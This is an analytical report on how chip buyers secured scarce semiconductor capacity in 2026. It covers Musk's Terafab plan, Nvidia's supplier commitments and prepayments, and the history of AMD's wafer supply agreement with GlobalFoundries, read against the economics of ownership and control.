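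The April figures come from The Next Web's *Intel joins Musk's Terafab as foundry partner in $25B chip megaproject* (2026), which gives an initial target of 100,000 wafers a month. IBS estimates that a 2nm fab with half that capacity costs $28 billion, which implies $56 billion for the full target. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026) reports a similar figure, $55 billion, from a public notice that SpaceX filed in Grimes County, Texas. The match may be a coincidence, since Terafab would also package chips and make memory.

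The $16.8 billion is less than a third of SpaceX's lower estimate. If the companies spent all of it on 2nm processor lines at IBS's costs, it would pay for about 30,000 wafers a month of capacity. It is less than the cost of one large leading-edge fab, though *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) describes it as a bet on turning a chip shortage into a homegrown supply chain.

The companies' long-term target is far bigger, at 1 million wafers a month. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reported that 700,000 of those wafers would be for memory, leaving 300,000 for processors. At IBS's costs, the processor lines alone would cost $168 billion, well above SpaceX's highest estimate. If each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures, those lines would also need about 84 standard EUV machines, almost exactly the number ASML plans to be able to build for the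 entire industry in 2027. *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that suppliers and analysts doubt both the schedule and the demand.

### How firm the plan is

In its May 2026 filing for a stock market listing, SpaceX reportedly described Terafab as a "general framework" without binding commitments. The quoted wording may not be exact, because it comes from *SpaceX and Tesla Are Building Their Own $119 Billion Chip Factory* (Park, 2026), an apparently machine-written analysis. In August, after the filing, the companies signed a tax agreement with Texas and, according to Park, made a nonrefundable payment of $10 million. That is about 0.06% of the announced cost of the first phase, too little to deter them from abandoning the project.

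Construction and machine orders are better evidence of commitment. Tesla began building a research fab next to its Austin car factory in April, and by late September, photographs of the Terafab site in Texas showed poured foundations and steel ready for more of them (Jin, 2026, *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*). The Korean company Hanmi has reportedly won an order for packaging equipment (Li, 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor reportedly lands first back-end foothold at Terafab*). But the foundations commit Tesla and SpaceX to only a small part of the plan, because most of the spending on machines comes later.

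Musk wants a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, a schedule he has called "very aggressive", according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). Blaschitz's figure for the United States is 38 months from permits to first wafers. At that pace, a mid-2026 start would put Terafab's first wafers in the second half of 2029, and volume production later still. TSMC, which has far more experience, does not expect commercial production at its possible Texas fab until 2031.

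Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* adds that the EUV machine could sit idle while builders finish the research fab. A wafer also takes months to process, so a test chip made with that machine is very unlikely to be ready by June. The companies could still meet the date by using an older process that needs no EUV, or wafers made elsewhere, but neither would show that Terafab can make leading-edge chips.

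### Intel's part

Neither Tesla nor SpaceX has run a leading-edge fab, and buying the machines doesn't give a company a process that produces working chips. Intel joined Terafab on April 7, 2026, offering its ability to "design, fabricate, and package ultra-high-performance chips at scale". Intel had strong reasons to join, since its foundry business had earned only $307 million from outside customers in its latest full year.

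Intel has not disclosed the nature or scale of its role in Terafab, according to Park. The Next Web reports that Intel will contribute 18A, its most advanced process in production. A fab due to open in 2028 or later might well need something newer, and Intel is offering its next process, 14A, to foundry customers, but there is no firm public evidence that Terafab has secured it.

Intel could license a process to Terafab and train Terafab's engineers, run Terafab's production lines itself, or make some of the chips in Intel's own fabs. Tesla and SpaceX would operate a fab only under the first arrangement. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in October that the cooperation would continue, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*.

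### TSMC's condition

Musk also approached TSMC. In early October, he confirmed the talks but said that his companies would build and operate Terafab themselves and that TSMC could rent part of it. TSMC first publicly acknowledged the talks on October 15, when C.C. Wei told investors that the company was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*).

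An analyst asked whether TSMC would own and run the fabs. According to the transcript 张 published, Wei replied that various kinds of cooperation were possible but TSMC had to operate the fab. Wei was more flexible about ownership than Ho had been in 2012, when the sums were much smaller and TSMC had no shortage on today's scale, but TSMC's position on operation had not changed.

A fab's operator sets the recipe for each machine, sees the data on every failed wafer and learns how to raise the yield. Musk wants to be closely involved in that work. At a Tesla fan event on October 10, he said that Terafab would start with existing machines, modify them to process more wafers, and build its own machines where the existing ones caused a bottleneck. 박 reports that some in the industry think chipmakers fear losing their know-how to a customer who could become a competitor. That fear would explain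 why Wei cares more about running the fab than owning it, though he did not give it as his reason.

Musk may be reconsidering the plan and might reopen talks with TSMC, according to a report by DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, relayed on November 3 by 凤凰网's *马斯克拟与台积电重谈Terafab合作 晶圆厂运营权成谈判焦点* (2026). The two sides could discuss joint investment, advanced packaging and a larger role for TSMC in building and running the fab. They had not settled the ownership shares or the division of work. DigiTimes relied on supply-chain sources and described possible talks, not an agreement.

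TSMC may build its own fab at a site in Brazos County, next to Terafab's county. TSMC hasn't said that the two projects are connected, but a fab there would give it less reason to accept Musk's terms.

Another refusal came in late November, when Samsung rejected Musk's proposal to commit to long-term memory purchases and help finance new plants, according to Carl Kawaja, a fund manager at Capital Group, quoted in EconoTimes' *Kawaja Says Samsung Declined Musk's Memory and Facility Proposals* (2026). Matei's *Elon Musk offered to finance a Samsung chip plant* (2026) reports that Musk first made the proposal in June. PlayGround.ru's *Илон Маск пытался купить заводы Intel, TSMC и Micron для Terafab*, citing the Korean outlet The Elec, reports that Musk tried to buy production plants from Intel, TSMC and Micron before turning to partnerships. This second-hand account fits the pattern of refusals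 but needs better confirmation.

### Who owns, runs and uses each fab

Terafab appears twice in the table because Musk and TSMC have described incompatible versions of it.

| Case | Building | Machines | Who runs the process | Who may use the output | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's and Qualcomm's 2012 offers | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | The buyer alone, on the lines it wanted | Nothing, because TSMC declined |
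| Samsung's first Taylor fab | Samsung | Samsung | Samsung | Tesla for its own chips; other customers for theirs | A $16.5 billion contract with Tesla to 2033, with its detailed terms secret |
| Terafab as Musk describes it | SpaceX and Tesla | SpaceX and Tesla | SpaceX and Tesla, with undefined help from Intel | SpaceX and Tesla, and perhaps TSMC in a rented part | A reported $10 million payment and whatever machine orders the companies cannot cancel |
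| Terafab on TSMC's condition | Undecided | Undecided | TSMC | Undecided | No announced agreement |

None of these buyers has obtained a working fab of its own. Tesla has the firmest deal, but it is a supply contract with Samsung. Tesla owns neither the building nor the machines at Taylor, and Samsung runs the process and sells capacity there to others. Terafab would be an exception if Tesla and SpaceX built, equipped and ran it, and they would no longer depend on an independent foundry that could refuse their orders. In December 2026, Terafab had foundations and some equipment on order, but no agreed process or confirmed operator for volume production. If TSMC joined on its own terms, Musk's companies might own a fab and still depend on TSMC to run it.

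Money alone has not been enough to change this. Samsung signed Tesla's contract in 2025, when its Taylor fab was nearly empty, and Intel joined Terafab when its foundry had few outside customers. But Samsung refused Musk's money for memory plants in 2026, when AI demand had put memory makers in a strong position. Buyers are most eager to pay for a fab during a shortage, when experienced manufacturers least need their money.

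## How do the largest buyers reserve supply without a fab?

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI accelerators, owns no fab. It reserves supply by committing to buy it years ahead and by paying suppliers in advance to expand. By late October 2026, its commitments to suppliers totaled $390 billion, almost eight times as much as a year earlier.

### Nvidia's commitments

| End of quarter | Supply and capacity commitments | Revenue in the quarter | Cost of the goods sold | Quarters of cost covered |
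|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $68.1 billion | $17.0 billion | 5.6 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

The first two commitment figures come from Gerut (2026), *What AI bubble?*; the next two from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*; and the last from Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The final column divides the commitments by what Nvidia spent on the products it sold that quarter. In a year, Nvidia's commitments grew from about ten months of this spending to more than three years, at each quarter's rate. Its sales are growing so fast that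 it will use up the supply sooner.

Shilov gives a larger total of $540 billion for all of Nvidia's commitments, but that includes promises to its customers as well as to its suppliers.

Nvidia has published a schedule of when the July commitments fall due. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2028 is roughly calendar year 2027.

| Fiscal year | Supply and capacity commitments due |
|---|---|
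| Rest of 2027 (August 2026 to January 2027) | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 | $6 billion |
| 2031 | $5 billion |
| 2032 and later | $1 billion |
| Total | $279 billion |

Nvidia must pay about 96% of the money by January 2029, so it has committed little beyond the next two and a half years. A new fab takes about that long to build and many more years to pay for itself.

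The first row is surprisingly large. Nvidia's August forecasts imply it would use only about $60 billion of parts in those six months. The other $32 billion or so is probably for inventory and advance payments. Even with that added, the July commitments covered at most about two-thirds of the $180–190 billion that Nvidia could expect to spend on its products in fiscal 2028. It still had to order the rest, and some of that may be processor wafers, since customers usually place firm orders with foundries fairly late.

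Nvidia's schedule doesn't separate memory from processor wafers or packaging. The company says only that the increase from $119 billion to $279 billion was "primarily related to the procurement of memory". If "primarily" means more than half, memory accounts for more than $80 billion of the July total. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, attributes the whole $279 billion mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. That may be right, but Nvidia's statement covers only the increase.

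Part of the increase may also reflect higher prices. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. She lowered the forecast for Nvidia's gross margin from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the end of the fiscal year, which implies that the cost of goods sold would rise by about 14% per dollar of sales. Nvidia had just signed the largest supply commitments in its history, which evidently secured volume but did not fully protect it from higher prices.

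### Why wafers are not enough

An accelerator needs processor dies, memory, a packaging slot, a substrate (the base of the package) and time on a testing machine. If each accelerator uses two dies and eight stacks of HBM, then

accelerators = the smallest of (good dies / 2, HBM stacks / 8, packaging slots, substrates, testing slots)

The line in the earlier example runs 10,000 wafers a month, enough for 210,000 accelerators, which need 1.68 million stacks of HBM. If only three-quarters of the memory arrives, the buyer can finish 157,500 accelerators. The dies for the other 52,500 sit in storage, along with any substrates the buyer has bought for them.

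Those dies come from 2,500 wafers, which cost $50 million at $20,000 each. The delayed sales are worth far more. Nvidia estimates that a data centre site in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million of its processors and bring in $150–200 billion, or at least $100,000 for each processor and the equipment around it. At that rate, the missing memory delays more than $5 billion of revenue a month. A buyer with so much at stake can afford to pay generously for the scarcest part, even if it is a cheap one.

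Testing matters for a similar reason. Suppose each of the two dies and eight memory stacks in a package has a 1% chance of a hidden fault, and one fault ruins the package. Then about 90% of packages (0.99^10) work, and each failure usually wastes nine good parts. Testing each part before assembly avoids most of that waste, but test machines can also be in short supply.

Nvidia did not have enough of these parts in August 2026. Kress said customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double in fiscal 2028, but that the company expected growth of only about 70% because of limited supply. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had secured a lot of supply but "we just need a lot more".

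### The October agreements

On October 21, 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with six suppliers. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes the agreements as reserving capacity at nearly every stage of the supply chain. The terms in the table come from *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (杨亮, 2026).

| Supplier | What it provides | What Nvidia contributes | Planned expansion |
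|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden (Japan) | Substrates | A prepayment of several billion dollars | Three times the current capacity at its Ono plant, with new output from early 2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics (South Korea) | Substrates | Support for upgrades and a new plant | Immediate supply from existing lines, then new capacity |
| Unimicron (Taiwan) | Substrates | A capacity reservation agreement | New output from the second quarter of 2027, reaching full capacity in mid-2028 |
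| Amkor (United States) | Packaging in South Korea | An agreement to expand | More than four times the capacity for interposer wafers by the end of 2028 |
| KYEC (Taiwan) | Testing | A $1.1 billion prepayment | A new American site, with volume production from April 2027 |
| SPIL (Taiwan) | Optical engines, which turn electrical signals into light for networks | An agreement to expand | 15 times the capacity by mid-2027, then double that by the end of 2028 |

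Together, the three substrate agreements should give Nvidia 2.5 times its current substrate capacity within three years. Nvidia also expects its testing capacity to double between 2026 and 2027, partly through expansion in Singapore.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics is a new substrate supplier for Nvidia. The two companies will jointly invest in dedicated production lines, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026). (ABF is the insulating film between a substrate's layers of wiring.) The supplier expects Nvidia to take a significant share of its substrate output by 2028 but gave no figure, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Targets 2.5 Times Current Substrate Capacity Over Three Years* (2026).

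Amkor had already signed a $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement with Nvidia in July (Evertiq, *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement*, 2026). It included a prepayment for American capacity, according to Hsiao's *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands* (2026). On November 17, Nvidia (2026) announced that the July and October agreements total nearly $3 billion and include prepayments.

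Nvidia also announced new agreements that day. Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, will expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level, with the increase due in the third quarter of 2028. SPIL will use several billion dollars from Nvidia to increase the packaging capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by mid-2029. The project runs from making interposers through assembly to final testing.

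The same announcement names TSMC as a partner but mentions no prepayment to TSMC and no dedicated wafer line for Nvidia. A TSMC executive says that working closely with Nvidia helps the foundry plan and prepare its capacity. Nvidia has therefore obtained dedicated capacity from companies that make substrates and packages, while TSMC appears to have kept the flexibility it defended in 2012.

Suppliers' finances probably explain much of the difference. Customer prepayments are small compared with TSMC's capital budget, but $1.1 billion is a large sum for a testing company that wants to open its first American site. Smaller suppliers also risk more by building for one customer who may leave, so they value advance payment more.

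Most of this capacity will arrive between 2027 and 2029. The main exception is the supply from Samsung Electro-Mechanics' existing lines, which Nvidia can have immediately.

### Memory makers and their own suppliers

Memory is the hardest part for Nvidia to secure because HBM has only three large suppliers. All three have long-term contracts with Nvidia, according to 정. Nvidia's schedule of commitments gives a rough idea of how long those contracts last. Memory accounts for most of the recent increase in commitments, and only $12 billion falls due after January 2029, so most of the memory commitments must end by then.

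The contracts are part of a wider change in how Micron sells memory. DigiTimes reported in September 2026 that Micron said the shortage was reshaping the market through long-term deals and custom designs. Memory prices have historically swung much more than foundry prices, and a fab built in a boom often opens in a slump. Long contracts appeal to memory makers because the customer's commitment protects them from these risks until the contract ends.

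In July 2026, Micron also signed a ten-year agreement with GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese maker of blank wafers, and provided $500 million in support. *Micron's 10-year deal with GlobalWafers signals tighter 12-inch supply* (Chen, 2026) describes it as the longest supply agreement in GlobalWafers' history and potentially the largest.

Nvidia's commitments mostly end in early 2029, but Micron is committed to its silicon wafer supplier until about 2036. If AI demand weakens around 2030, Nvidia can decline to renew, while Micron may still have to buy wafers, depending on the minimum volumes in its agreement. Micron evidently considers a shortage of blank wafers the greater danger. It can also use them for memory in phones and PCs, which lowers the risk of a surplus.

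Commitments by AI companies further down the chain can be much weaker. On October 1, 2025, OpenAI announced letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix to supply memory for Stargate, its data centre programme. The two manufacturers would aim to produce 900,000 wafers a month of DRAM, the memory used in HBM. That exceeds Terafab's much-doubted target of 700,000 memory wafers a month, which is itself comparable to Samsung's entire DRAM capacity.

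The letters of intent set a target of 900,000 wafers but did not oblige OpenAI to buy them or Samsung and SK Hynix to build the capacity. A company exaggerating its needs could have signed the same letters at almost no cost, so on their own they gave the manufacturers little reason to start a new fab. Under Cachon and Lariviere's model, a much smaller order with a penalty attached would have been more persuasive.

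OpenAI's target may also include memory that Nvidia would buy. By August 2026, OpenAI's existing and planned commitments amounted to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, and Nvidia buys the memory for its own accelerators. If Samsung added OpenAI's target to Nvidia's orders, it could count the same memory twice and overestimate how much the data centres need.

### Who pays when the rules change

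A buyer that makes firm commitments is left with the parts if it loses its market. Nvidia had designed the H20, a processor for AI data centres, for sale in China under earlier American export rules. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the chip there. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended that month, equal to about a tenth of its revenue.

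The charge covered unsold H20 stock and parts that Nvidia had already promised to buy. Nvidia had warned investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but the final figure was lower because it reused some materials. It recovered another $180 million in the following quarter. Chinese customers still wanted the chip when the rule changed, and the suppliers were not at fault. Nvidia bore the loss because it had committed to buying supply before it knew whether the government would let it sell the chip.

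American permission to sell processors to China did not restore Nvidia's business there. Nvidia said in November 2025 that large orders from China had not arrived because of geopolitical problems and growing competition. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, shipments of its older Hopper processors to China under American licences brought in less than 1% of its data centre revenue. Nvidia now assumes no sales of data centre processors to China in its forecasts.

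The sums at risk have grown since then. If a new rule made 5% of the October 2026 commitments useless, Nvidia would lose $19.5 billion. The loss would depend on how far production had gone, because Nvidia can use memory and blank substrate capacity in other products, and in a shortage it could probably resell some of what it didn't need. A finished chip designed to satisfy one country's rules is much harder to redirect.

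Nvidia's promises to its customers add to the risk from a fall in demand. It guarantees some data centre leases and has agreed to pay for part of the capacity at some cloud companies if nobody else rents it. The lease guarantees, including a deal signed in August 2026, could cost it up to $108.5 billion. A general slump in AI could make these payments due at the same time as those to its suppliers. At the end of July, Nvidia had $56.6 billion in cash and securities, about a fifth of its supply commitments, so it is relying on future sales to pay for most of them.

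Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* reports that before Huang left the company, he had apparently begun to question whether the strategy was sustainable. Kress, now both interim chief executive and finance chief, had defended the supply commitments in August as essential for Nvidia's next products and said they gave the company confidence in its growth.

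### Apple and the custom chip designers

Apple secures capacity by being the first large customer for each new process. By November 2025, it had reportedly reserved more than half of TSMC's planned 2nm output for 2026. Çelebi (2025) attributes this figure to the Taiwanese outlet Money UDN in *Apple reserves over 50% of TSMC 2nm capacity for 2026*, but TSMC has not published it.

TSMC expected to be able to make more than 100,000 2nm wafers a month during 2026. If Apple reserved half of that capacity, it would get at least 50,000 wafers a month without owning a fab. IBS priced a 2nm fab with an output of 50,000 wafers a month at $28 billion. Apple may not have paid a deposit either, if it still orders as it did in 2021, when it reportedly made no prepayments to TSMC.

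The reservation took little capacity directly from Nvidia, one of TSMC's biggest customers, because Nvidia's current accelerators use TSMC's 3nm and 5nm processes. But those lines were already booked until late 2026, and Çelebi reports that Huang attended TSMC's sports day in November 2025 and asked for more wafers.

Google, Amazon and OpenAI also design AI chips, but they often order them from the foundry through another company. Google decides what its accelerators, called TPUs, should do, and Broadcom helps turn that into a physical layout, supplies circuits that move data between chips, and arranges manufacturing at TSMC. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with Broadcom to develop and deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators by the end of 2029.

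A partner like Broadcom has experience with the foundry's process and, because it orders for several clients at once, can claim more capacity than a newcomer could get alone. In August 2026, chip designers told Liu that technical strength and cost were no longer enough to win customers, who now also wanted proof of stable and sufficient supply (*Cloud AI chipmakers race to secure capacity with long-term deals*, 2026). But an AI company that relies on its partner's allocation also depends on how the partner divides it among clients.

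Amazon designs chips through its own company, Annapurna Labs, and with outside partners. According to supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), Annapurna had recently gained more of TSMC's 3nm capacity as Amazon sent the foundry more AI chip designs. The sources also said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging.

### What is left for smaller buyers

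Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia's purchasing denies its rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other suppliers. A wafer or substrate reserved for Nvidia is unavailable to anyone else, but it is harder to establish whether the reservations leave other buyers worse off, because those buyers would face a shortage in 2026 even if Nvidia ordered everything at the last minute.

The clearest evidence of delay comes from large companies. According to Manufacturing Dive, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise have had to compete for chips and have lengthened the waiting times for their AI servers. A start-up that orders one chip design from TSMC has far less bargaining power than either company, so it probably waits at least as long, but there is little public data on how much capacity start-ups request and receive.

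Higher memory prices have spread well beyond AI. Nvidia says expensive memory and systems slowed its sales to owners of consumer PCs. These PCs use a different type of memory from AI accelerators, but some of the same manufacturers make both. Nvidia can pass on much of the increase. It plans to raise prices in early 2027 and expects its gross margin to recover to 72–73%. A small chip designer with a weaker product would find it harder to charge more.

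Small buyers also can't afford the main method large ones use to escape the shortage, which is to fund their suppliers' capacity. Wang (2026), in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*, reports that AMD, Nvidia's largest direct competitor, is investing in its suppliers' capacity as Nvidia does. A start-up can't prepay $1 billion for a testing site. If TSMC has begun to limit how much each customer can order on credit, a start-up may struggle to reserve even ordinary wafers.

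Nvidia and its suppliers can argue that much of the new capacity would not exist without these commitments, because suppliers build too little when they bear all the risk of an idle factory. For KYEC's American testing site and the expansion of Ibiden's Ono plant, for example, Nvidia is paying to cover much of that risk before production starts. Other buyers could eventually use some of this capacity, particularly if Nvidia's demand falls and its suppliers need new customers.

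But the reply applies only to capacity that would not have been built anyway. Samsung Electro-Mechanics will start by supplying Nvidia from existing lines. Unless those lines were idle, other customers will get less. It is also uncertain how much suppliers would have expanded on their own, given such strong demand and rising prices.

Even an expansion that depends entirely on Nvidia's money can leave other customers with less supply. Suppose a supplier makes 100,000 substrates a month and sells 40,000 to Nvidia and 60,000 to everyone else. If it triples capacity to 300,000 and Nvidia reserves 200,000, the other customers' supply rises to 100,000. If Nvidia reserves 260,000, their supply falls to 40,000. The published agreements generally give the size of the expansion but not the share left for other customers, so outsiders can't tell whether those customers will get more or less.

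Unlike Nvidia's rivals, buyers of finished accelerators benefit from the capacity Nvidia reserves. Large cloud companies have secured a lot of the resulting output. Amazon, for example, plans to deploy another 2 million Nvidia processors by mid-2028. Yet in the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia's data centre sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 102% over the year, while sales to its other customers grew by 138%. Some of those other customers are smaller cloud companies that rent their machines back to the largest ones, so the figures overstate how much independent buyers received. They still suggest that Nvidia's hold on supply has hurt competing chip designers more than it has hurt Nvidia's smaller customers.

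## Does a dedicated-capacity contract give the customer control?

A customer that reserves capacity can usually keep other companies from using it. Control of a fab involves more than that, though, and it helps to separate five powers:

- deciding what the fab makes
- deciding who receives the output
- setting the price
- running the process
- deciding whatever the contract leaves open

A contract can give the customer a say over the fab's output, who receives it and its price, and sometimes over parts of the process. The power to decide matters the contract doesn't cover is easier to overlook, but it matters a great deal in a ten-year agreement because nobody can foresee everything that might happen to a fab.

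### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. They argue that owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it. In their example, a publisher orders a set number of copies of a book from a printer. If the publisher later wants another print run that the contract doesn't mention, the owner of the press decides whether to do it. The two will probably agree on a price, but because the printer can refuse, it gets a larger share of the profit.

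A factory raises many such questions. *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* gives the speed of the production line, the number of shifts and machine maintenance as examples. A chip contract might also leave open whose wafers the foundry should process first after a power cut, or when it should convert its machines to a newer process.

Owning the asset does not always give the customer control. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their contract fixes the quantity and price of coal but does not specify its ash content, so the mine can deliver high-ash coal and charge extra for cleaner coal, which is another example of the hold-up problem. If the power plant bought the mine, it could order the manager to dig cleaner coal and dismiss one who refused. But if nobody else could run the mine, the manager could demand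 a huge raise, and the plant would gain very little from the purchase.

Leading-edge fabs come close to that exception because so few companies can run one. If TSMC operated Terafab, as it insists on doing, it would keep much of its bargaining power there no matter who owned the building.

Ownership also has a drawback in this theory. A manager who loses control has less reason to look for improvements, since the new owner can take part of the gains. That would matter in a fab, where higher yields depend on many small improvements by the people who run it.

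### What AMD agreed to in 2009

Few contracts for advanced chips are public, but AMD has published much of its long agreement with GlobalFoundries. In March 2009, AMD transferred its fabs to the new foundry, which was backed by an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government. The foundry needed AMD's orders to keep the fabs busy, and AMD needed somewhere to make its processors. AMD's *Wafer Supply Agreement* (2009) bound the two companies for ten to fifteen years.

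AMD had to buy all its processors from the foundry, except for a limited share that it could order from a second manufacturer at older nodes. Once the foundry had a working 32nm process, AMD also had to buy a minimum share of its graphics chips there, rising over five years. AMD needed the foundry's consent to sell its graphics business unless the buyer took over this commitment, while the foundry could make chips for any customer.

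| Power | Who held it under the 2009 contract |
|---|---|
| What the fab makes | AMD, within its allotted capacity and on processes that both companies had approved |
| Who receives the output | AMD, for chips of its own design |
| Price | A formula based on the foundry's costs for processors; market prices for graphics chips |
| Running the process | The foundry, which had to follow an agreed procedure before making major changes |
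| What the contract leaves open | The foundry as owner of the fabs, though a joint committee handled disputes |

The foundry could not reject processor orders that matched AMD's binding forecast. If AMD wanted more, the foundry had to make a good-faith effort to supply it but did not have to take capacity promised to other customers. If AMD used less than its allotted capacity, it had to cover the fixed costs of the idle part. The foundry would try to sell that capacity to others and reduce AMD's bill accordingly, but it could fill its own unallocated capacity first.

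AMD could have an independent auditor verify the cost calculations behind the foundry's processor prices, and the foundry could have one verify that AMD was not buying too much elsewhere.

AMD had weak remedies if the foundry failed to deliver. The two companies would agree on a plan to fix the problem, and AMD could order more from the second manufacturer if AMD was about to fail to supply its own customers. The contract could end early only by mutual consent or after a deadlock over the foundry's business plan. When it ended, AMD would have up to 24 months to move production, but during that time it would owe some costs regardless of how many wafers it took.

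### What AMD paid to change the deal

The companies renegotiated repeatedly, and the balance of obligations shifted over time.

| Period | What bound AMD | What bound GlobalFoundries | What AMD gave for more freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | Near-exclusive purchases of processors; fixed costs of unused capacity | Supplying AMD's binding forecast | Nothing yet |
| 2012 | The same exclusivity, with some 28nm chips exempt; payment for a full year's volume | Delivering that volume, with time to catch up | $425 million and its shares in the foundry, then $320 million |
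| 2016–2018 | Annual purchase targets; fees on some wafers bought elsewhere | Fixed prices for 2016, then a framework for setting them | $100 million and a warrant worth about $235 million |
| 2019–May 2021 | Exclusivity at 12nm and above; annual purchase targets | Supplying AMD on agreed terms | No new payment identified here |
| 2022–2025 | Annual purchase targets; prepayments | Minimum annual capacity for AMD | Exclusivity had ended |

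The first change came after only two years, when AMD (2011) announced a new pricing method for that year's processor wafers. AMD said the method would encourage GlobalFoundries to keep improving its 32nm yields.

In March 2012, AMD bought a temporary exemption for certain processors. AMD (2012) described them as 28nm products, but the companies redacted that detail from AMD's *Wafer Supply Agreement Amendment No. 2* (2012). In return, AMD paid $425 million, handed back its remaining shares in GlobalFoundries and gave up its board seat. The cash price was effectively lower, because GlobalFoundries also dropped some other payments that AMD might have owed in 2012. But AMD had to pay the $425 million even if GlobalFoundries broke the agreement, and it had to move the exempt chips to GlobalFoundries later.

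The same amendment required AMD to pay for an agreed volume of wafers in 2012. If AMD ordered too few and GlobalFoundries could not resell the capacity, AMD owed the full price of the shortfall, and GlobalFoundries would still deliver those wafers. In the earlier formula for shortfall payments, s was 100%. If GlobalFoundries fell behind, it could catch up later in the year, and AMD would pay only for the wafers it received.

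AMD could also get more products released from exclusivity if a new committee approved by majority vote. AMD appointed four of the eight members, and GlobalFoundries and its Abu Dhabi investors appointed the other four, so AMD could not win a vote without support from their side.

By December, AMD wanted fewer wafers than it had promised to buy. It agreed to pay another $320 million to reduce its fourth-quarter purchases, Silicon Semiconductor reported. It spread the payments over a year, with $200 million due at the end of 2013 (AMD, 2012).

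Exclusivity cost AMD money again in 2016, when it wanted to use another foundry for some 14nm and 7nm products. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2016), it paid $100 million and gave a subsidiary of Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi investment company, the right to buy 75 million AMD shares at $5.98 each. AMD valued that right at about $235 million. The total of about $335 million was more than half of what AMD expected to spend on GlobalFoundries' wafers that year. From 2017, AMD also owed GlobalFoundries a quarterly fee based on certain wafers AMD bought from another foundry.

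The 2012 and 2016 deals cost AMD about $1.08 billion, excluding those quarterly fees and the shares it gave up. They show how tightly a long contract can bind a customer, but they are not a good test of Grossman and Hart's theory. The contract spelled out the exclusivity, so GlobalFoundries did not need residual rights to charge AMD for leaving.

GlobalFoundries' decision to abandon 7nm in 2018 is a better test. Two years earlier, it had agreed with AMD on a framework for working together on that process, but AMD's summary of the 2016 deal mentions no right to prevent GlobalFoundries from abandoning it. The owner of the fabs made the decision, as the theory predicts, and AMD had to rely on other foundries for its most advanced chips. In January 2019, the companies amended the contract to let AMD use any foundry at 7nm and below, while GlobalFoundries kept its exclusivity at 12nm and above,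 according to AnandTech's *AMD and GlobalFoundries Update Wafer Supply Agreement*.

The remaining exclusivity ended in May 2021, during the chip shortage. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2021) announced that GlobalFoundries would reserve a minimum annual capacity for AMD at 12nm and 14nm from 2022 to 2024. AMD agreed to prepay for some of the wafers and to pay part of the shortfall if it bought less than its annual target. It expected to buy about $1.6 billion of wafers over those three years. In December 2021, the companies extended the deal to the end of 2025 and raised the total to $2.1 billion, according to AnandTech's *AMD and GlobalFoundries Wafer Supply Agreement Updated Once More*.

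AMD got both a capacity guarantee and the freedom to buy elsewhere only twelve years after it gave up its fabs. By then, GlobalFoundries was making chips for AMD only on older processes, so exclusivity was probably worth less to the foundry than a firm order.

### What the customer gains

The best argument that control moves to the customer is that a binding reservation stops the foundry from giving the capacity to someone else. GlobalFoundries had a similar duty to its other customers, so even AMD could not demand the capacity reserved for them. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments would be worth much less if its suppliers could sell the reserved capacity to a higher bidder.

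A designer also controls where its chips go, at least at first. AMD licensed the foundry to make its designs only for AMD and took ownership of the wafers at the foundry's shipping dock. A foundry under such a contract may resell the customer's unused machine time, but it cannot use that time to make the customer's chips for a rival.

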